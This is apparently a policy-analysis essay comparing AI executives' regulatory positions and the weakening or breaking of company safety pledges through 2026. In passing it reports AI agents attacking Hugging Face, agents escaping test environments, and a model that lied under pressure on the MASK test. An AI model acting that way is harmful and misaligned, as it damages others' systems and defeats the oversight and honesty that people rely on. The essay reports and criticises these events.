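On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like that could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one of the few warnings by an executive that gives a timeframe, but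 he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so he would not be proved wrong if no such attack happened in 2027.

His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the access of an employee. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, as Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*, describes.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
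- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News reports that he thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible of these and a speed limit on self-improvement the hardest.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei did not think he had been wrong to ignore earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This is plausible as a point about laboratory research, but legislators could have used the extra time even if scientists could not. In his June essay he compared Congress to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and in September he listed public deliberation among the benefits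 of a slower pace. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* (2026) quotes him calling the speed of progress a sign "that we need to slow down".

### The draft bill that leaked in October

Five weeks after the September essay, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could act.

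Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, and found the draft weaker. Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

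Anthropic's own earlier statements are more awkward for the company. In June Amodei wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private evaluators, but the draft let them certify themselves. In 2025 the company wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, but the draft did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would also have overridden SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, all of which Amodei had listed in June as laws Anthropic helped pass.

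Anthropic had given some warning of that last point. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that accompanied his June essay, had called for "surgical" preemption, under which federal law would override state laws only on the safety functions it covered. Those three state laws cover frontier safety, so a federal law on the same subject could override them.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said some ideas from the September essay were too new, and he promised to rewrite the preemption wording. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Mowshowitz is right, and the newness of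 the September ideas cannot explain why the draft was weaker than the June framework.

### What the November essay asks Congress to require

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, named five things that he wanted in federal law. Parekh sets out most of the detail, and VandeHei and Allen give the length of the waiting period:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they sell it, and would disclose serious incidents.
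- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company, as bank examiners do, and check that its safety practices matched its descriptions of them.
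- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on research, but he now prefers thresholds.

Parekh observed that the second and fifth items together come close to requiring a licence to train models. That is much closer to Altman's written testimony of May 2023, which covered development as well as release, than to anything in Anthropic's October draft.

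Amodei also changed his position on state laws. In 2025 he was willing to let a national standard override them. He now says any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. He gave the urgency of the situation as his reason, but the change also followed criticism of the October draft.

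He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that, he added, "we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change the company's mind, or who would judge it. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already want to stop training new models.

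### Fourteen days

Anthropic is trying out its own speed limit, with a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the delay to move staff to security work and says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

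Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was appalled. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50.

Some arithmetic supports him. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each generation would then add 360 to 540 days, which at least reaches the bottom of Amodei's range. Waiting 14 days would add only 84. Both totals are upper limits, since the company can do other work on the next model while it waits.

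A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so Anthropic is not necessarily being hypocritical when it asks for a 60-day delay and waits 14 days. But the difference between the two numbers roughly measures how much less delay it will accept when no rule requires it.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis's position has changed less than Amodei's. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should treat AI risk as seriously as climate change, and suggested beginning with an international scientific panel like the one for climate. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms pay for their own supervision. It would write and run tests in areas that matter to national security. Huamani reports that Hassabis expected the body to need industry money to attract good technical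 staff and pay for large-scale testing.

In that arrangement, the companies being examined would pay their examiners, which is an obvious weakness. Amodei's embedded evaluators have a similar problem unless someone other than the developer chooses and pays them.

In September Hassabis said of Amodei's essay that "the direction is correct", though the details needed work. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. He has consistently favoured international cooperation and expert testing. In 2026 he also began to support a slower pace, but he has not given a figure for how much slower.

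### Microsoft: Smith, Nadella and Suleyman

In May 2023, Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed a plan about as strict as Altman's. Developers of highly capable models would need a licence, and would have to give notice of large training runs and test their models before release. Smith supported licensing again before the Senate in September 2023, but at the May 2025 hearing he joined Altman in opposing prior approval. His position changed roughly as much as Altman's, though the headlines were about Altman. Both can partly defend the change on the grounds that licensing and prior approval are different rules.

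Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2024 that global standards for AI were desirable. In September 2026 he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the process. The change was mostly one of emphasis. His later position also suited Microsoft, which sells other companies' models as well as its own and would not want two of its suppliers writing the rules.

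Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has been more consistent. His 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, argued that a company should need approval to release a state-of-the-art AI, just as it does to launch a rocket. In late 2026 he told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". He criticised Anthropic in September for treating its model, Claude, too much like a person, which he thinks makes AI harder to control. That dispute is about how to build AI safely, and he and Amodei could still want the same law.

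### Elon Musk

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. When he introduced the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would build it well.

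Many founders of AI companies have reasoned this way, and the argument is hard to refute because no single company can stop the race by leaving it. But the letter had asked for a six-month pause, which a company could carry out alone, and Musk's company did not wait six months.

He has been more consistent on legislation. He supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when most of the industry opposed it, and reposted Amodei's essay in September 2026 with the words "Dario is right". He has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about who should check models before release. In the summer of 2026 he told the *Economist* that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release, and that rival companies should have a week or two to examine it. Rivals would certainly look hard for faults, but they would also have a reason to report faults that weren't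 there if the model was better than their own.

### Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote in September 2026 that each laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace, and that companies already face significant liability for harm. In September 2023, after a private meeting with senators, he had said that Congress should engage with AI and that government was ultimately responsible for balancing the interests involved. The later statement is compatible with the earlier one but gives government a smaller role. His clearest change was on open release. In July 2024 he argued for letting anyone download and modify models, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it released that way.

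Nvidia's Jensen Huang has barely changed his position. In September 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist told senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. In June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He responded to the 2026 warnings by saying "we don't need any new laws", because a company will wait to release a product until it is confident that customers would like it. Customers do punish bad products, but they have less reason to mind dangers to other people, and Huang did not explain how the market would deal with that.

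A test that looked only for reversals would rate Huang highest of the eight, because he has consistently opposed regulation. His consistency doesn't show whether he is right. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 make the science-fiction line harder to defend, and critics could reasonably ask Nvidia whether it still holds that view.

| Leader | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 | Change |
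|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Compulsory tests before release (2023); transparency laws (2024 and 2025) | Power to block models (June); slower progress (September); power to block training and a 60- to 90-day wait (November) | Moved twice, to lighter rules and then to much stricter ones |
| Hassabis | Extinction statement; international scientific panel | Industry-funded standards body; support for pacing | Same direction, with pacing added |
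| Smith | Licences (2023); against prior approval (2025) | No comparable new proposal | Moved to lighter rules |
| Nadella | Global standards | Pacing and evaluators, if a few companies are not in charge | Emphasis |
| Suleyman | Approval before release of the most advanced AI | "No path forward without regulation" | Stayed put |
| Musk | Six-month pause, while founding xAI; support for SB 1047 | Slowdown; review by competitors | Stayed put on danger; changed on who should check |
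| Zuckerberg | A role for Congress; open release of models | Each company sets its own pace | Emphasis on regulation; moved on openness |
| Huang | Rejected Amodei's warnings | No new laws | Stayed put |

### Whether the warnings are marketing

President Trump dismissed the September warnings as a "HOAX" that would help China. David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and after the November essay he alleged regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that favour them. He also worried about compliance costs, including for the many businesses that build small custom models.

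Anthropic's June framework largely meets that objection. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training), and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up below those limits would be exempt. But so would small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which also worry safety advocates.

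Large companies could also gain from a slowdown, because if every frontier developer slows down together, the leaders keep their lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A group of chatbot subscribers has sued over the companies' calls to slow down, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors. Still, the leaked draft is poor evidence of regulatory capture, because a company trying to burden its rivals would privately ask for heavy rules, and Anthropic privately asked for light ones. If self-interest shaped the draft, it was the ordinary wish to be regulated less. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from an administration that had already singled it out.

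Analysts who spoke to the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, had a different theory. They pointed to the midterm elections and to the money that AI companies and their investors hoped to make from selling shares to the public. Later events partly test this theory. By 30 November the elections were over and Anthropic's shares were trading on the Nasdaq, yet Amodei asked for stricter rules than before. OpenAI had postponed its own listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, which would be odd if the safety talk were meant to sell shares. But both motives remain, because a listed company still cares about its share price and, as Parekh notes, Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation for the new Congress in January. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before, though one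 morning's trading cannot show why they rose.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. It can have this effect even if every warning is sincere.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to the cynics by citing early examples of Amodei's concern about AI. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was debating whether superintelligence could destroy humanity, and a 62-page record of the conversation survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. Alexander added that people with nothing to sell are just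 as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher.

This refutes the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. It also shows that he has hoped to get companies to cooperate for at least nine years, so he did not make up the second step of his September plan for the stock market. But Alexander went too far in calling all the cynical stories "clearly false". People can sincerely believe in a danger and still choose the remedy, wording and timing that suit their company. Amodei did not ask the industry to slow down until September 2026. By then AI had sped up, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic was about to sell shares, so either sincere concern or commercial calculation might explain the timing.

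Dates can rule out motives that arose after the belief did, but they cannot separate two motives for the same act on the same day. To do that, critics need cases where belief and interest would lead to different acts. Two such cases are the six-week training delay, which counts in Amodei's favour, and the October draft, which counts against him.

Opponents of the slowdown also have interests, which the Associated Press's analysts did not discuss. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that frontier developers train on, and Parekh points out that the limit on computing power Amodei considered in September would have directly reduced demand for them. Huang has said the same thing for years, and it has been good for Nvidia throughout that time.

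## Written safety promises that were weakened, replaced or not kept

When a company rewrites a promise about its own conduct, it changes what it is allowed to do, which an executive's new advice to Congress does not. The exact wording therefore matters more here than in most testimony. The promise that the most developers have signed dates from May 2024.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a Seoul summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that the companies were to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and let outsiders see how.

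Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable" and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If the company could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The weak point of this pause pledge is that each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

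The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and keeps a list of them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that twelve of the twenty signatories published one. The eight that did not keep the promise were Mistral, Inflection AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai), the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung, though IBM and Samsung had published documents on other aspects of AI governance. The count was still twelve in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

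METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The Seoul promise covers both, but only six companies had written conditions for both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company. Seven months later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the reviewers as calling this "moving the goalposts". The institute does not grade Microsoft or G42.

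### Anthropic removes its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to make them safe fell behind its ability to build them. Later versions turned this promise into a procedure. Anthropic would test a model for a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the model had the capability, the company had to put stated safeguards in place, or stop if it could not.

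Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the duty to stop. *Time* magazine reported that the company would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish more about the risks of its models. But under the new rule, Anthropic has no duty to stop when it is behind, however dangerous its model is, and its own leaders judge whether it is ahead.

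Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave one of the two reasons for the change. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. If a test result can force a company into a ruinous delay, the staff who run the test will be tempted to interpret it generously. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

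This problem is real and would get worse as models approached the thresholds, but it is mainly an argument for having someone else judge the tests. Anthropic instead kept judging its own tests and removed the consequence tied to the results. The change may have made its staff more candid about what their models can do, which would be useful, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that it did not make sense for the company to make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

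### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI never made a pledge as broad as Anthropic's, but the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set fairly strict limits. OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could release only models that scored medium or lower, and could not continue developing a model that scored critical.

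The second version, from April 2025, replaced the score with a judgement. METR quotes OpenAI as saying it will not deploy a model with a "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model with a "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. These are still conditions for stopping, as METR recognizes, but readers can no longer use a published score to check whether OpenAI has met them.

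The same version added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the rival has done this
- conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
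- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's

This is quite careful for a competitor clause. The duty to announce its use is especially valuable because it lets the public react. But the second condition becomes easier to satisfy as the rival becomes more reckless. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, a second one adds little to the overall risk, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards a long way while keeping them slightly stronger than the rival's. The least careful company able to build such a model would in effect set OpenAI's minimum safeguards, and OpenAI itself would decide when that had happened.

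Google DeepMind weakened its written commitment to pause in February 2025. In its original Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development", or take additional measures to the same end. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. It added that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The clause does not specify how many organisations, how similar the protocols must be, or whether Google would tell anyone that it had stopped following its own.

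A third version, published in September 2025, added thresholds for manipulation and for models that resist human control. So a framework can cover more risks while its promises get weaker, and counting the risks it lists wouldn't show that the promises had weakened.

### One word in Meta's framework

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published just before the Paris deadline, contains one of the plainest pause pledges in the industry. Meta promises that if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development". But Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that helps somebody make a weapon does not uniquely enable anything if a competitor's model would help just as much. Meta's definition of the danger has therefore included something like a competitor clause from the beginning, though few readers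 would look for one there.

It is debatable whether that makes Meta's pledge worse than OpenAI's. Anyone who relied on Meta's pledge could have read the condition from the first day. But OpenAI has to announce that it is using its clause, whereas Meta only has to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold.

### When rewriting becomes breaking

A company that openly changes a safety framework has not broken it. People who relied on the old version have a grievance, but they know it has changed and can leave, complain or write a law. If the company instead leaves the promise on its website and acts against it, it has also deceived them.

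On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its security for more dangerous models had to withstand, leaving out some sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under those security rules. Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog, and the narrower standard may well have been more sensible. But a rule does little to restrain a company if the company relaxes it shortly before it first applies.

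Revising its own policy may not release a company from a promise it made elsewhere. Anthropic was free to change its policy in 2026, but it had also told two governments in Seoul that it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that commitment. The Seoul text lets each company choose its thresholds, but it still requires the company to stop at whatever threshold it chooses. The competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind raise a milder version of the same problem, since the Seoul pledge makes no exception for what rivals do.

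The cases below concern promises that the company had not withdrawn when it acted.

**xAI's limit on lying.** xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version, in August, set a numerical limit, which few other frameworks do. xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The test first establishes what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else and counts how often it contradicts that belief. The limit is strangely generous, even though a score of 50% under this pressure does not mean that half of a model's ordinary answers are lies.

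One week later, Gallagher recounts, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. This argument has some merit, since a coding assistant rarely faces the situations that MASK sets up. But Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that takes actions than with one that only talks. If xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could also have written that down a week earlier.

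xAI has one textual defence left. Its framework introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones that the company "may utilize", in a passage that METR quotes. On that reading xAI promised nothing, and the 50% limit was a suggestion. Its next model in this story, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI might have made the model more honest or merely trained it to do better on the test, and a single score cannot distinguish between them.

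**Google's Deep Think.** In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is a material increase over Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% by any ordinary standard.

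The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety tests, and that these showed the model was "safe to launch". A week after releasing Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

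Google may have kept its promise if its second answer is true, because the wording Gallagher quotes requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. The first answer looks worse because, if the inference about the new model is right, Google pointed the public to tests of a different model for seven days. Higher puzzle scores don't show that a model is more dangerous, but Google had promised to find out whether it was, and outsiders had only Google's word that it had done so.

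**OpenAI's compute promise.** In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the processing power companies use to train and run models.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. When senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team, and would provide it over several years.

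OpenAI's reply differed from its 2023 announcement in two ways. The announcement was about controlling superintelligence, while the reply referred to "safety", which can include stopping a chatbot from insulting its users. But the reply also left out the words "secured to date" and spoke of 20% of the company's computing resources, which could be a much larger amount. If a company's computing power tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), a fifth of what it had at the start would be less than 7% of the total after one year, about 2% after two, and under 1% after three.

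Technically, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its original promise. But outsiders cannot check whether it is on course without knowing how much compute it had in 2023 and which projects it counts as safety. The pledge sounded precise because it gave a percentage, but OpenAI did not publish the total to which the percentage applied. xAI's limit, despite its faults, at least let outsiders see that a model had exceeded it.

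In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, without some of the safeguards that critics thought its safety framework required at that level. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", but Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was clear. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

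### The case for breaking a promise that binds only you

Kaplan's defence, stated more fully than he stated it, is that if only one company stops developing AI, others will continue. Its customers and some of its researchers will go to competitors, and if those competitors are less careful, the world may end up in more danger than if the company had carried on.

The argument that pausing lets rivals get ahead excuses a broken promise only if their lead would do more harm than the pause would prevent. Anthropic has not published an estimate of either harm. The argument is strongest for a long pause with several rivals close behind, and much weaker for a delay of a few weeks. It does not excuse a company that failed to publish a framework or gave a confusing answer about which model it had tested, because keeping those promises would have given rivals very little advantage.

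Since Anthropic dropped its pledge, companies have shown that they can sometimes pause their work. Anthropic postponed a stage of training by at least six weeks in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Both pauses were short and voluntary, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would have honoured a pledge to stop for a year.

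Critics reply that this was foreseeable. Anthropic had strong competitors in September 2023 and knew it would have more. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that these policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that frontier training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies who pay for them will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Even a developer that began with the best intentions would have to behave like any other business to keep its funding. Gallagher, who quotes them, thinks events proved them right.

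Anthropic's own documents support the critics here. From October 2024, a footnote in its policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged how dangerous AI had become and pressed the US government to regulate. The company had therefore foreseen the problem and written an exception for it, but in 2026 it removed the rule instead of using the exception.

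The pledge was arguably a gamble. Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would turn it into law, and both happened to some extent. Eleven more companies published frameworks, and California now requires large developers to have one (Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply). There might have been less to copy if companies had promised only what was commercially safe. But the people who relied on the pledge did not know it was a gamble. Anthropic could have made a more honest, though less impressive, pledge in 2023 by saying that it would lapse if rivals had not matched it by a certain date.

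Gallagher, one of the sharper critics, writes that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone, and Kaplan gives the same cause. On both accounts, the obvious remedy is a promise that every leading developer makes at once. The two disagree about what a company owes people until then.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies made a written safety promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September 2026. President Trump, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. He reportedly then drafted the text. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting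 but did not sign.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

The accord commits each company to four steps, which *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes at length. The steps had no dates at first. The White House published some dates on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

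| Step | What the company promised | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Give a team the power to check that the controls work and to fix problems | Team formed by 31 December |
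| Outside assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator test whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December; no date for finishing |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the teams and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January |

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies already did some of these things or had already promised them. The second step is useful if companies mean it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report from the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI might have listened to an internal team with real authority.

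However, the accord requires less than the Seoul pledge. None of its steps requires a company to set a danger threshold or hold back a model that crosses one. All six companies had pledged in Seoul not to develop or deploy such a model, so their second promise omits the hardest part of the first. The omission has one advantage, which is that companies don't need a competitor clause in a promise to hire an auditor.

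There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Companies have reasons to expose a rival's failures, but they seldom see inside one another's laboratories, and a company that exposed a rival would invite the same scrutiny. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Earlier that day Trump had promised never to stifle AI's growth.

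The government has at least assigned people to follow it up. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). By the middle of the month it had started work with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026). The December deadlines came out of its meeting with the six companies. The White House commitments of 2023 got less follow-up, since nobody had the job of monitoring them.

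Companies have continued to make promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements on human-centred AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The accord would be a better test of whether voluntary promises work, because its deadlines are only weeks away.

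The outside assessment is the step most likely to produce something the public can check, and it has drawn the most criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, found a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she would gain from a stricter rule, but the question is a good one. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly doubted whether Anthropic's own arrangements for outside evaluators would provide meaningful oversight. A more basic problem is that the accord requires companies to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check.

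## Scoring companies against their promises

Six companies must hire auditors under the September accord, and those auditors may get to see internal records. Everyone else has to judge companies mostly by what they publish. Researchers and campaigners have scored companies against a rubric, asked experts to grade them, and watched their websites for changes. OpenAI got 83% in one of these exercises and a C in another, so it helps to know how each score was produced.

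### Turning eight commitments into thirty questions

Seven companies agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
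- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

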